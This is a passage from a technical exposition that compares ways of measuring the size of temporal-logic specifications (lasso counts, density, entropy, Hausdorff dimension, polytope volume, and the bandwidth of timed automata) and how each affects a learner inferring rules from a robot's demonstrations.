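| No lava before the first charger | 160 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| Return to a charger again and again | 194 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Reach a charger | 260 | 0.80 | almost 1 | 1 |

At a fixed length all these sizes are positive, so the size principle works again. With lassos of length four, each demonstration that keeps returning to a charger favours the rule "return to a charger again and again" over "reach a charger" by 1.3 to 1, and ten favour it by 19 to 1. At length 100, ten demonstrations favour it by only 1.2 to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the length of the lassos, even though each describes an endless run.

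Counting lassos also counts some behaviours more than once. Four lassos of length four describe "plain for ever", because the loop may start at any of the four positions. The 324 lassos describe only 279 different endless behaviours.

### Density

Finkbeiner and Torfah define the density of a rule as the limit of the fraction of lassos that satisfy it as the lassos grow longer. They prove that this limit exists for every omega-regular rule, meaning every rule that a finite automaton can check on endless behaviours. These include all LTL rules. The density of "a until b" is 2/3, the same as its length on the number line, because a long random lasso ends up in the same final groups of states as a random endless run.

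For finite behaviours, the share that satisfies a specification is not guaranteed to converge as the length grows. For example, the share that satisfies "the run has an even number of steps" alternates between 0 and 1 each time the length increases by one.

Rules that finite automata cannot express can also lack a density over infinite behaviours. Torfah (2019), in *Model Counting for Reactive Systems*, constructs one that accepts a behaviour if the length of the shortest lasso describing it falls in certain ranges. Suppose the rule accepts lengths from 1 to 9, rejects 10 to 99, accepts 100 to 999, and so on. Most lassos can be shortened by a few steps at most, so almost no lassos of length 50 satisfy the rule and almost all of length 500 do. As the length grows, the share of lassos that satisfy the rule keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so the rule has no density.

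This rule has probability 0 under random tiles. A lasso's digits repeat, so lassos correspond to fractions on the number line. All fractions together have length zero, so a random endless run is almost certainly not a lasso. The two measures of size agree on LTL rules, but they give weight to very different sets of behaviours.

Torfah also shows how to bound a probability by counting the beginnings that guarantee the run will satisfy the rule and those that make that impossible. For "a until b", of the 256 possible four-step beginnings, 170 guarantee success, 85 make it impossible and one leaves it undecided, so the probability lies between 0.664 and 0.668. For "return to a charger again and again", every finite beginning leaves the outcome undecided, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1 however many steps we include.

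### How hard the exact answers are

*Efficient Analysis of Unambiguous Automata Using Matrix Semigroup Techniques* (2019) explains how to compute the probability in polynomial time if the automaton has exactly one accepting run for each behaviour it accepts. Every LTL formula has such an automaton, but it may be exponentially larger than the formula, so Finkbeiner and Torfah's general method takes exponential time. Even deciding whether an LTL formula has a density above 0 is PSPACE-complete.

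The difficulty of counting the lassos of a fixed length k that satisfy an LTL formula depends on whether k is written in unary, where 100 takes a hundred marks, or in binary, where it takes seven digits. Torfah and Zimmermann (2014), in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, prove that the problem is #P-complete when k is in unary and #PSPACE-complete when k is in binary. #PSPACE is the counterpart of #P for machines with polynomial memory and no time limit.

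In the unary case, a machine can guess a whole lasso and check it in polynomial time, so the number of its accepting runs equals the number of lassos. In the binary case, the lasso may be exponentially longer than the input, so the machine cannot store it. Torfah and Zimmermann's machine instead guesses the lasso one step at a time, working backwards from the end. It stores which parts of the formula are true at the current and next steps, and what it assumed about the final step, which it needs to check that the loop closes.

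Both hardness results hold even for rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps, such as "never touch lava". For such rules, Finkbeiner and Torfah had earlier found an algorithm that suits short rules about long behaviours, because its running time grows linearly with k but doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

### Rough counts in the repair of specifications

Software engineers have found a use for counts that take much less computation. A specification is unrealisable if no controller can guarantee it against every behaviour of the environment. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an arbiter that shares a resource between two processes. It must eventually grant every request, but grant nothing while the resource is unavailable. If the resource stays unavailable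 for ever, the arbiter can't do both. One repair is to assume that the resource becomes available again and again. Another is to replace the second rule with "never grant both processes access at once".

The AuRUS program searches for repairs by changing and recombining parts of formulas. It scores each candidate on whether it is realisable, how much of the original text it keeps, and how many of the original behaviours it keeps. The third score averages the fraction of the old rule's behaviours that the new rule allows and the fraction of the new rule's behaviours that the old rule allowed. For the four-step robot, changing "avoid lava" to "both" would score 0.97, and changing "avoid lava" to "reach a charger" would score 0.58.

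Counting lassos exactly was too slow for this search, so AuRUS counts finite beginnings instead. It builds an automaton for the endless behaviours, treats each accepting state as a place where a run may stop, and multiplies matrices to count the paths of length k that end in one. For "whenever p holds, q holds at the next step", with k = 4, this gives 108. The exact number of lassos is 351, which is larger because each beginning can have up to four loops. The counts are closer as shares of their totals: 42% of all possible beginnings and 34% of all possible lassos.

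Brizzio and colleagues tested whether the rough counts put formulas in the right order. They took ten sets of 50 random formulas and ranked each set by rough count and by exact count. At length ten, the rankings agreed in nine sets, and in the other set two formulas were out of place. The rough counts took 2 seconds per set and the exact counts about 6,100. An earlier approximation based on regular expressions took about 100 seconds and misplaced eight formulas per set on average. All these formulas had to be small enough for exact counting, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy on the larger specifications that AuRUS was built for.

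AuRUS repaired all 26 unrealisable specifications in the main experiment, and found on average 23 times as many repairs as random changes did. Most of this advantage came from the realisability check, without which the search did no better than random changes. In the best settings, the behaviour count made up only 5% to 20% of the total score. Including the count produced more repairs, and they were usually closer to the original, but the researchers measured closeness with the same similarity scores that had guided the search.

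*ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rough counts to resolve conflicts between goals. In one example, a mine pump must switch off when there is methane and switch on when the water is high, so the goals conflict when both happen. A known fix is to require pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. On 25 specifications, ACoRe's two genetic algorithms always found at least one resolution. For eight specifications with a fix written by engineers, they found that fix or a more general one in three cases. An unguided search did so in two cases, and simulated annealing, which also used the counts, did so in one. One of the genetic algorithms gave the count a weight of only 0.1, so these results are weak evidence that counting helped.

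Rough counts are good enough to guide a search that checks each result by other means. A Bayesian learner needs more accurate ones, because errors in size compound with each demonstration. If it used 42% instead of 34% for one candidate and the exact size for another, the odds between them would be wrong by a factor of about eight after ten demonstrations.

The rough method can also rank two rules in the wrong order. The usual automaton for "return to a charger again and again" has two states and accepts when the latest tile was a charger, so the rough method counts the 27 four-step behaviours that end on a charger. For "no lava before the first charger", it counts 40. The exact lasso counts are 194 and 160 respectively, so a learner that relied on the rough counts would mistake the looser rule for the stricter one.

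## Infinite behaviours measured by growth rate

The fraction of endless behaviours that avoid lava is zero, and so is the fraction that stay on plain tiles. Yet the first rule leaves the robot two choices at every step, while the second leaves it only one. Counting the beginnings of behaviours distinguishes the two rules. Of the 3ⁿ possible beginnings of n steps, 2ⁿ avoid lava and only one stays on plain tiles.

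The entropy of a rule is the exponential rate at which the number of allowed beginnings grows. Asarin, Cervelle and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Games and Matrix Multiplication Games*, give the usual definition:

H(φ) = lim sup (1/n) · log |Bₙ(φ)|,

where Bₙ(φ) is the set of n-step beginnings of endless behaviours that satisfy φ. The "lim sup" is the highest value that the sequence keeps returning to or approaching. Logarithms to base 2 give bits per step. For the robot we can use base 3, the number of tile kinds, so that "anything goes" has entropy 1. "Never touch lava" then has entropy log 2/log 3, or about 0.63, and "stay on plain tiles" has entropy 0.

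The idea comes from Claude Shannon's work on how much information a channel can carry. According to *Regular Language Distance and Entropy* (Parker, Yancey and Yancey, 2016), Chomsky and Miller later applied it to finite automata. *Topological Entropy of Formal Languages* (Schneider and Borchmann, 2018) uses a similar name for a different quantity, which is 0 for every set of finite behaviours that a finite automaton recognises.

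### The largest eigenvalue

Consider the rule that the tile after lava must be plain. Its automaton needs two states, "free" and "after lava". From "free", a plain tile or a charger leads back to "free", and lava leads to "after lava". From there only a plain tile is possible, and it leads to "free". The transition matrix is

M = [2 1; 1 0].

The rule allows 3 beginnings of one step, 7 of two steps, 17 of three, 41 of four and 99 of five. Each count is roughly 2.414 times the one before. This factor is 1 + √2, the largest eigenvalue of M. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv.

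The entries of v, used as weights, explain the growth. A beginning has weight 2.414 if it ends in "free" and 1 if it ends in "after lava". A beginning that ends in "free" has three continuations, with a total weight of 2 × 2.414 + 1 = 5.83, which is 2.414 times its own weight. A beginning that ends in "after lava" has one continuation, with weight 2.414, which is also 2.414 times its own weight. The total weight after n steps is therefore exactly 2.414ⁿ⁺¹. Since every beginning weighs between 1 and 2.414, the number of beginnings lies between 2.414ⁿ and 2.414ⁿ⁺¹. The entropy is log 2.414/log 3, or 0.80.

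The automaton has to be deterministic, as it does for exact counts. It must also contain only states from which the robot can still satisfy the rule. The three-state automaton for "reach a charger and never touch lava" has a matrix with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3. The 3 comes from the "failed" state. Without that state, the matrix is [1 1; 0 2] and its largest eigenvalue is 2.

"Both" therefore has entropy 0.63, the same as "never touch lava", so entropy doesn't show whether the robot must eventually recharge. The two rules also have the same beginnings, because a robot that has avoided lava so far can always reach a charger later.

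### Requirements that can always wait

Entropy is unaffected by any requirement that the robot can keep postponing. "Reach a charger", "return to a charger again and again" and "from some point on, stay on chargers" can all still be satisfied after any finite beginning, so each has entropy 1. Asarin, Blockelet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic behaviour in temporal logic*, conclude that entropy measures only the safety component of a rule, the part whose violations show up after finitely many steps. They still prefer it to probability, which is 0 or 1 for most rules of interest about infinite behaviours.

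They mainly asked what happens when such a requirement has a deadline. Suppose the robot must be on a charger at least once in every t steps. The entropy is 0.63 for t = 2, 0.82 for t = 3 and 0.99 for t = 10. As t grows, the entropy approaches 1, the entropy of "return to a charger again and again".

For "From some point on, stay on chargers", the entropy with a deadline does not approach the entropy without one. If that point must come by step t, the robot has only finitely many free choices, so the entropy is 0 however large t is. Without the deadline, the entropy is 1. Asarin and colleagues give algorithms that decide, for two large classes of formulas, whether the entropy with deadlines approaches the entropy without them.

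### Hausdorff dimension

Hausdorff dimension, a measure of size from fractal geometry, removes this jump. To find the dimension of a set of endless behaviours, we choose beginnings of at least n steps so that every behaviour in the set starts with one of them. We give each beginning of ℓ steps a weight of 3^(−αℓ) and find the lowest possible total weight over all such choices. As n grows, this lowest total tends to infinity if α is small and to zero if α is large. The dimension is the value of α at which the limit switches from infinity to zero.

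For "never touch lava", there are 2ⁿ lava-free beginnings of length n. Each has weight 3^(−αn), so their total weight is (2/3^α)ⁿ. As n grows, this total goes to infinity if 3^α < 2 and to zero if 3^α > 2. The dimension is the value of α at which 3^α = 2, about 0.63, which equals the entropy.

For "from some point on, stay on chargers", we can use beginnings of different lengths to cover the set. Every behaviour in it is a finite beginning followed by chargers for ever, so we can number them all. For any α above zero and any positive bound, we cover the first behaviour with a beginning long enough to weigh less than half the bound, the second with one that weighs less than a quarter of it, and so on. The total weight is then below the bound, however small the bound is. The set therefore has weight zero for every α above zero, and its dimension is 0, although its entropy is 1.

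The dimension is never larger than the entropy. Hao proves in *The Dimension and Entropy of ω-Languages* that the two are equal for closed sets that finite automata can recognise. A set is closed if it contains every behaviour whose beginnings are all allowed. "Never touch lava" is closed, but "From some point on, stay on chargers" is not, because an endless run on plain tiles breaks the rule even though every beginning of that run is allowed.

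An algorithm by Ludwig Staiger computes the dimension from a deterministic Muller automaton, which lists the sets of states that a successful run may visit infinitely often. For each set, the algorithm deletes all other states and finds the largest eigenvalue of the remaining automaton's transition matrix. The dimension is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue found across all the sets. Dimension therefore depends only on the choices a run has after it settles into a successful pattern, while entropy also counts earlier choices.

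| Rule | Entropy | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Never touch lava | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Never touch lava, and reach a charger | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| After lava, the next tile is plain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| From some point on, stay on chargers | 1 | 0 |
| From some point on, never touch lava | 1 | 0.63 |
| Return to a charger again and again | 1 | 1 |

### Three axioms for weakness

Engineers who repair an unrealisable specification by adding assumptions about the environment want the weakest ones that are enough, since a controller that relies on less works in more situations. Logical implication can rank two assumptions only if one implies the other. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, look for a number d(φ) that ranks the rest, with a higher number for a weaker formula. They propose three axioms:

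1. If φ₁ implies φ₂, then d(φ₁) ≤ d(φ₂).
2. If φ₂ has at least as many beginnings as φ₁ at every length from some point on, then d(φ₁) ≤ d(φ₂).
3. If φ₁ implies φ₂ but φ₂ does not imply φ₁, then d(φ₁) < d(φ₂).

No measure can satisfy both the second and third axioms for all LTL rules. "Reach a charger" and *true* have the same beginnings, so applying the second axiom in both directions makes their numbers equal, but the third axiom requires *true* to have the higher number.

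Hausdorff dimension always satisfies the first axiom. Cavezza and colleagues say that it also satisfies the second, but they argue this only for invariants, which are rules that must hold for every pair of neighbouring steps. Their own example, "eventually always a", is a counterexample to the second axiom. It has as many beginnings as *true*, but its dimension is 0, while *true* has dimension 1.

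The third axiom can fail even for invariants. "Always stopped" implies "once stopped, stay stopped", but not the reverse, yet both have dimension 0. The first rule allows one beginning of each length and the second allows n + 1 beginnings of length n, which grows too slowly to raise the dimension above 0. The researchers prove that the axiom does hold between two invariants if the weaker one is strongly connected, meaning that after any allowed beginning the system can return to a situation where all its original options are open. "Never touch lava" has this property, but "once stopped, stay stopped" does not, because stopping is irreversible.

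### Comparing fairness conditions

The paper is about GR(1), a part of LTL that is common in controller design. A GR(1) assumption combines conditions on the first step, invariants, and fairness conditions, which require something to happen again and again. A fairness condition on its own always has dimension 1, so Cavezza and colleagues also measure the behaviours it excludes. "Return to a charger again and again" excludes behaviours that eventually stop visiting chargers, and these have dimension 0.63. "Return to a charger or a plain tile again and again" excludes only behaviours that eventually stay on lava for ever, and these have dimension 0. The second condition counts as weaker because it excludes less.

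Their full measure pairs the dimension of the whole formula with the dimension of the behaviours that the fairness conditions remove. A formula is weaker if its first number is higher, or if the first numbers tie and its second is lower. They prove that this ordering never contradicts implication between formulas with the same invariants, but justify it only heuristically when the invariants differ.

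Different specifications can still get the same pair. Adding "return to a charger again and again" to "never touch lava" excludes the lava-free behaviours that eventually stay on plain tiles. The set of these excluded behaviours has dimension 0, as does the empty set, so the specification gets the pair (0.63, 0) with or without the charger requirement.

The researchers tested the measure on assumptions that two existing programs had generated for a three-floor lift and for a protocol that lets devices share a data bus. The table gives some results for the lift.

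| Added assumption | Dimension | Dimension of what fairness removes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses a button at least every second step | 0.775 | 0 |
| Someone presses a button again and again | 0.793 | 0.5 |
| Someone presses button 2 or 3 again and again | 0.793 | 0.598 |
| Someone presses button 1 again and again | 0.793 | 0.695 |

The first assumption implies the second and is also stronger by the measure. Neither of the last two implies the other, but the one that offers a choice of buttons is weaker by the measure, as expected.

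For the bus with two devices, the measure separated 32 of 36 pairs of assumptions and implication separated 23. With four devices, the measure separated 108 of 136 pairs and implication separated 94. These figures show how often the measure breaks ties, but not whether it breaks them correctly, because there is no independent standard for which of two incomparable assumptions is weaker.

With eight devices, computing the measure for all 158 formulas took 15 hours. In the same time, the researchers could check only a small fraction of the 12,403 pairs of formulas for implication. Building deterministic automata took over 99% of the time spent computing the measure, and finding eigenvalues took almost none.

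### A quotient for infinite sets of finite behaviours

The count of behaviours can also be infinite when each behaviour is finite, if they have no maximum length. In *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications*, Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues (2020) compare a specification with a log of what a system did. They define precision as the size of the set of behaviours that the log and the specification share, divided by the size of the specification. For recall, they divide by the size of the log instead. Measuring size by counting would make precision zero for every specification that allows runs of any length, because its count is infinite.

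Entropy gives a finite number, but counting only runs of length exactly n can leave it undefined. For a rule such as "the run has an even number of steps", the count is zero whenever n is odd, so the growth rate has no limit. Parker and colleagues therefore count the runs of length up to n, and prove that the limit then exists for every finite automaton.

Polyvyanyy and colleagues need a size that strictly increases whenever a specification gains a behaviour, but entropy can stay the same. Parker and colleagues show that the union of two sets has the larger of their two entropies, so adding a set that grows no faster leaves the entropy unchanged. "Reach a charger" and "anything goes" therefore have the same entropy, because they differ by 2ⁿ runs out of 3ⁿ. The problem is worse for a finite log, because its automaton has no loops and so the automaton's largest eigenvalue is 0 whatever the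 log contains.

Polyvyanyy and colleagues fix this by letting runs restart. They add a new symbol that leads from every accepting state back to the start, so the automaton accepts series of runs separated by this symbol. For "both", this adds a transition from "charged" to "clear", which changes the matrix from [1 1; 0 2] to [1 1; 1 2].

| Specification | Largest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue with restarts |
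|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2.62 |
| Avoid lava | 2 | 3 |
| Reach a charger | 3 | 3.62 |
| Anything goes | 3 | 4 |

To see why restarts work, let aₖ be the number of allowed runs with k steps. Each run and the symbol after it take up k + 1 places in the series, and the new eigenvalue λ is the number that satisfies

Σ aₖ/λᵏ⁺¹ = 1.

An additional run of any length adds a positive term, so λ has to rise to bring the sum back to 1. Short runs affect λ most, because a run's term shrinks exponentially with its length.

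The ratio of two of these eigenvalues is therefore not a share of behaviours. For "both" and "avoid lava", the ratio is 2.62/3, or 0.87, although 99.999% of lava-free runs with up to twenty steps reach a charger. The two rules differ mainly on very short runs, such as a single step on a plain tile.

Polyvyanyy and colleagues compared their precision measure with nine others from process mining, the field that studies such logs. In one test, the specification became steadily looser, so precision should have kept falling, but several measures soon stopped changing. In another, two specifications described the same 120 orders of five actions, one by listing them and the other by allowing the actions in parallel. Only two of the nine other measures gave both specifications the same score. Each of the nine violated strict monotonicity in at least one case. The new measure is strictly monotonic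 by construction, so its success in these tests is little evidence that its values are useful.

Computing both precision and recall took under ten minutes for 13 of 15 logs from real organisations. The slowest computation took 161 minutes, for a log whose automaton had 105,387 states.

### Growth rates in a likelihood

A learner could try to replace the size |φ| in the likelihood of an n-step demonstration with λⁿ, where λ is the growth rate. This would leave out a factor that grows no faster than a polynomial in n. Parker and colleagues draw on a theorem by Uriel Rothblum, which implies that the true count is λⁿ times such a factor.

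The omission is sometimes harmless. Suppose a twenty-step demonstration satisfies both "never touch lava" and "after lava, the next tile is plain". The demonstration favours the first rule over the second by 52 to 1 using exact counts and by 43 to 1 using growth rates.

When two rules have the same growth rate, only the factor that the growth rate omits distinguishes them. "Start on a charger and never touch lava" has the same growth rate as "never touch lava" but half as many behaviours at every length, so ten demonstrations that satisfy both should favour the stricter rule by 1,024 to 1. "Touch lava at most once" also has the same growth rate, but it allows 2ⁿ(1 + n/2) behaviours, because the robot may also visit lava at any one of the n steps. At twenty steps that is 11 times as many as "never touch lava" allows, so ten lava-free demonstrations of that length should favour "never touch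 lava" by 26 billion to 1.

The omitted factor can also reverse the ranking, as with "touch lava at most five times" and "after lava, the next tile is plain", given three twenty-step demonstrations that satisfy both.

| | At most five times | Next tile is plain |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per step | 2 | 2.414 |
| Behaviours with 20 steps | 1.04 billion | 54.6 million |

The counts favour "next tile is plain" by 19 to 1 for each demonstration, or about 6,800 to 1 for all three. But the growth rates wrongly favour "at most five times" by 43 to 1 for each, or about 80,000 to 1 for all three. The growth rates rank the two rules correctly only for behaviours of at least 67 steps, and more demonstrations of the same length make the mistake worse.

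The eigenvalues with restarts are no better here. At twenty steps, they would favour "both" over "avoid lava" by (3/2.62)²⁰, or about 15 to 1, for each demonstration, although the exact counts differ by one part in a million.

Cavezza and colleagues suggest breaking ties with the Hausdorff measure, which is the minimum total weight of a cover at the α where that minimum switches from infinity to zero. Staiger (2015), in *On the Hausdorff measure of regular ω-languages in Cantor space*, studies how to calculate it. The measure is 1 for "never touch lava" and 1/2 for the version that starts on a charger, so it recovers the missing factor of two. But it is infinite for "touch lava at most once", because each step at which the visit could happen adds another 1/2, and endless behaviours have infinitely many steps.

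The learner needs neither quantity when the demonstrations have a known length. Finding λ already requires a deterministic automaton, and repeatedly squaring that automaton's matrix gives the exact count for that length.

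## Behaviours with real-valued states and times

A robot's position, speed and timing vary continuously, so even a single step can go in infinitely many ways. A learner can measure the volume of the set of satisfying behaviours instead of counting them. This volume is a length for one real-valued quantity, an area for two, and so on. A demonstrator who picks uniformly from a set of volume V gives each behaviour in it a probability density of 1/V, so smaller sets still get higher likelihood.

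### Seconds or metres per second

Suppose a robot takes between 10 and 50 seconds to cover 100 metres. The rule "at most 20 seconds" allows 10 of the 40 seconds in this range, or 25%. If we describe the same runs by average speed, the range is 2 to 10 metres per second. The rule then requires at least 5 metres per second, which allows 5 of the 8 metres per second in the range, or 62.5%. The rule accepts exactly the same runs under both descriptions, but its share of the range rises from less than half to more than half.

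The choice can also reverse the ranking of two rules. A run of 18 seconds satisfies both rules in this table.

| Rule | Share of the range in time | Share of the range in speed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 seconds | 25% | 62.5% |
| At least 16 seconds | 85% | 53% |

Ten such runs favour "at most 20 seconds" by about 206,000 to 1 if the learner measures time, but they favour "at least 16 seconds" by 5 to 1 if it measures speed.

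Switching from seconds to minutes would not matter here, because it divides every length by 60. But speed is not a fixed multiple of time, so a uniform measure on speed gives a one-second interval near the fast end of the range 25 times the weight of one near the slow end. Recording the floor material of plain tiles had a similar effect on the robot's counts, because it split some behaviours into more versions than others.

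Switching from seconds to milliseconds changes the relative sizes of sets of behaviours when the behaviours contain different numbers of real-valued quantities. Suppose a robot beeps once or twice within two seconds. The possible times of a single beep form a line of length 2, and the possible pairs of times form a triangle of area 2, so single beeps make up half of the total. In milliseconds, the length is 2,000 and the area is 2,000,000, so single beeps make up 0.1%. A learner can avoid this by comparing each demonstration only with behaviours that have the same number of events.

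### Computing a volume

Suppose the robot makes two trips of 10 to 50 seconds each, and the rule allows at most 60 seconds in total. The possible pairs of times form a square, and the pairs that satisfy the rule fill the half below a diagonal. With more variables, a list of linear inequalities joined by "and" describes a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces. Computing its volume exactly is #P-hard, but Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found an FPRAS. Later work reduced the running time from roughly n²³ to roughly n³ for n variables. The constants are still large, and practical programs avoid them by giving up some of the guarantees.

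Rules that contain "or" are harder to measure, because their solutions form a union of polytopes that may overlap. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) gives the example of two squares with sides of 20. Each has an area of 400 and they share an area of 100, so their union has an area of 700. Earlier programs cut such shapes into pieces that do not overlap, but this can produce far too many. In one case, 7 overlapping polytopes became 20,595 separate ones.

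The program ttc keeps the overlapping polytopes and processes them one at a time, scattering random points in each at a fixed density. With one point for every 10 units of area, it puts about 40 points in the first square. When it reaches the second square, it deletes the 10 or so points already there, then adds about 40 new ones. The 70 or so points that remain represent an area of about 700. Deleting the old points prevents double counting, much as the ordering rule does in the FPRAS for automata. If there are too many points to store, the program halves the density and drops each point with probability 1/2.

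The estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true volume with probability at least 1 − δ. The program can still take exponential time, because a formula may describe exponentially many polytopes. On 1,131 test problems, ttc solved 1,112 and the best earlier program solved 145. *A Tool for Computing and Estimating the Volume of the Solution Space* (2015) describes an older program, VolCE, that computes exact volumes for medium-sized formulas and estimates for larger ones.

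A related method, weighted model integration, gives each point a weight and integrates the weight over the solutions. A learner can then write a rule in one unit and measure it in another. For the 100-metre run, a weight of 100/t² at time t integrates to 5 between 10 and 20 seconds and to 8 over the whole range, and the ratio 5/8 gives the 62.5% for speed.

### What pact counts

*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* introduced pact, a program that also accepts formulas with real-valued variables. It counts the settings of chosen discrete variables for which at least one choice of the other variables satisfies the formula, rather than computing a volume. Suppose a rule allows a robot to use first gear at exactly 2 metres per second and second gear at any speed up to 10. If the gear is the chosen variable, pact's count is 2, because each gear counts once however many speeds it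 allows.

The chosen variables must be bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. The program uses random constraints to divide their settings into cells, as ApproxMC does, and gives the same guarantee for a chosen ε and δ.

With an hour per problem, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, pact solved 456 of 3,119 problems, and the best earlier program solved 83. Few of these successes involved real numbers. Of the 456, 284 contained only arrays and bit-vectors, and 124 others contained floating-point numbers but no real arithmetic. The two categories with real arithmetic had 65 problems, of which pact solved 31 and the earlier program none. On 64 problems with known counts, pact's estimates were off by 3% on average and 26% at most. Most of these problems had no more than 500 solutions, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on large counts.

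A learner could still use this kind of count for continuous behaviours by rounding them. If the discrete variables record a time to the nearest tenth of a second, the count is the number of distinct rounded values that satisfying behaviours can produce. This count is positive even for a rule such as "exactly 20 seconds", whose set of satisfying behaviours has zero volume.

### Volume growth per event

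Many tasks constrain when events happen. A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition may require a clock to be within whole-number bounds and may reset some clocks to zero. A behaviour is a list of events with their times.

If a behaviour has n events, the delays between them are n real numbers, so the allowed delays fill a region of n-dimensional space. The rate at which the region's volume changes with n plays the same role as entropy does for discrete behaviours. For example, suppose any two consecutive delays between a robot's beeps must total at most one second. The volume is 1/2 for two delays, 1/3 for three, 5/24 for four and 2/15 for five, and in the long run each further delay multiplies it by about 0.64. Under a second rule, that every delay must be at most half a second, each delay multiplies the volume by 0.5. If a demonstration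 with ten delays satisfies both rules, it favours the second by 14 to 1.

This measure fails for some rules that a robot can follow for ever. Any rule that fixes an exact delay has volume zero. *Bandwidth of Timed Automata* (Asarin, Degorre and colleagues, 2023) also describes a less obvious case with two alternating events, which can be pictured as flashes of a red and a blue light. Red flashes must come less than a second apart and blue flashes more than a second apart. The blue light therefore falls further behind the red one with every flash, but never by a full second, because it has to flash before the next red flash. In the paper's example, the lag rises from 0.3 seconds to 0.6, 0.8, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.955. Rising sequences of n lags fill at most 1/n! of the space, which is about 1 part in 3.6 million for ten lags, so the volume shrinks faster than by any constant factor per event. Automata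 like this are called thin, while thick automata have volumes that change by a roughly constant factor per event.

### Covering at a fixed resolution

Another approach starts from the observer's precision. Suppose a stopwatch is accurate to within ε. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of behaviours needed so that every satisfying behaviour is within ε of one of them, and let M(ε) be the largest number of satisfying behaviours that can all be more than ε apart. For times between 0 and 1 second and ε = 0.01, N(ε) is 50 and M(ε) is 100. In general, M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

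Rules with zero volume now get a positive size. In the 100-metre run with ε = 0.1, one time is enough to cover "exactly 20 seconds", while "at most 20 seconds" needs 50, so a run that fits both rules favours the first by 50 to 1. With ε = 0.01, the odds are 500 to 1. The learner still has to choose what to measure, because runs that match to within a tenth of a metre per second may not match to within a tenth of a second.

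Asarin and colleagues treat two lists of events as within ε of each other if every event in either list has an event of the same kind in the other at most ε away. The lists may have different numbers of events, so this definition also handles the robot that beeps once or twice. It does not distinguish a very quick double beep from a single one, and it does not depend on the order of simultaneous events.

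The bandwidth of a timed automaton is the logarithm of the number of behaviours needed to cover all its runs of up to T seconds, divided by T, as T grows. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits per second. Asarin and colleagues prove that every timed automaton belongs to one of three classes, depending on what happens to the bandwidth as ε shrinks:

- Meager: the bandwidth stays below a fixed limit. An example is a robot that sends one of two signals exactly once a second.
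- Normal: the bandwidth grows in proportion to log(1/ε). An example is a machine whose cycle takes five to six seconds and includes two delays that it can vary freely.
- Obese: the bandwidth grows in proportion to 1/ε. An example is a robot that may send either of two signals at any moment, as often as it likes.

The table gives the approximate bandwidth of each example in bits per second.

| Example | ε = 0.1 s | ε = 0.01 s | ε = 0.001 s |
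|---|---|---|---|
| One of two signals every second (meager) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two free delays per cycle (normal) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Two signals at any time (obese) | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

Temporary freedom does not add to the bandwidth. A robot that may signal at any moment during its first five seconds but never afterwards has a bandwidth of zero. The red and blue lights are also meager, because their timing becomes more and more constrained.

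Volume per event and bandwidth can size the same rule very differently. One of Asarin and colleagues' automata is both thin and obese, meaning that its volume collapses as events accumulate but it can convey a very large amount of information per second. Deciding which class an automaton belongs to is PSPACE-complete.

The classes matter for inference because they determine how the evidence depends on the precision of the record. Suppose a one-minute demonstration satisfies both a meager rule and a normal rule like the ones in the table. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds about 1.3 bits per second to the size of the normal rule and nothing to the size of the meager one. Over the minute, this adds about 80 bits, which multiplies the odds in favour of the meager rule by about 10²⁴. More precise timing would therefore make the learner far more confident in the meager rule, even if the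 robot did exactly the same thing.

### Exact bandwidth for meager automata

Asarin, Degorre and colleagues (2024), in *Computing the Bandwidth of Meager Timed Automata*, show how to find the exact bandwidth of a meager automaton by turning it into a graph with fixed delays. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible clock values into regions, so that all values in a region have the same whole-number parts and the same order of fractional parts. Each region is a point, a line segment, a triangle or a higher-dimensional counterpart.
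2. Replace every region, and every corner, edge and face of it, with its central point. Keep a transition between two of these points only if it has a single possible delay and joins shapes of the same dimension.
3. Combine events that happen at the same moment, and make the resulting graph deterministic.
4. Write zᵈ for each transition with delay d, collect these terms in a matrix M(z), and find the root z₀ of det(I − M(z)) = 0 that is closest to zero. The bandwidth is log₂(1/|z₀|).

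The transitions dropped in the second step can occur only a limited number of times in any run, so they do not affect the long-run rate.

An example with a single state shows the last step most easily. Suppose a robot repeats two moves in any order, one taking exactly 1 second and the other exactly 2. The equation is 1 − z − z² = 0, and its root closest to zero is 0.618. The number of possible runs grows by a factor of 1/0.618, or about 1.618, per second, so the bandwidth is 0.69 bits per second.

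Asarin and colleagues apply the method to a version of the alternating events in which each event also carries one of two labels. The delays vary continuously, but the method reduces them to one event every half second. The equation is 1 − 4z = 0, so the bandwidth is log₂ 4 = 2 bits per second, or one bit for each label.

The computation takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The method does not cover normal or obese automata, whose exact bandwidth Asarin and colleagues leave to future work.

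### Why whole signals have no uniform measure

A temperature record with a value at every moment contains infinitely many real numbers, and no useful uniform measure exists for such signals. Under such a measure, adding the same signal to every member of a set would not change the set's size, and some narrow band of signals, such as those within one degree of a constant 20 degrees, would have a finite size.

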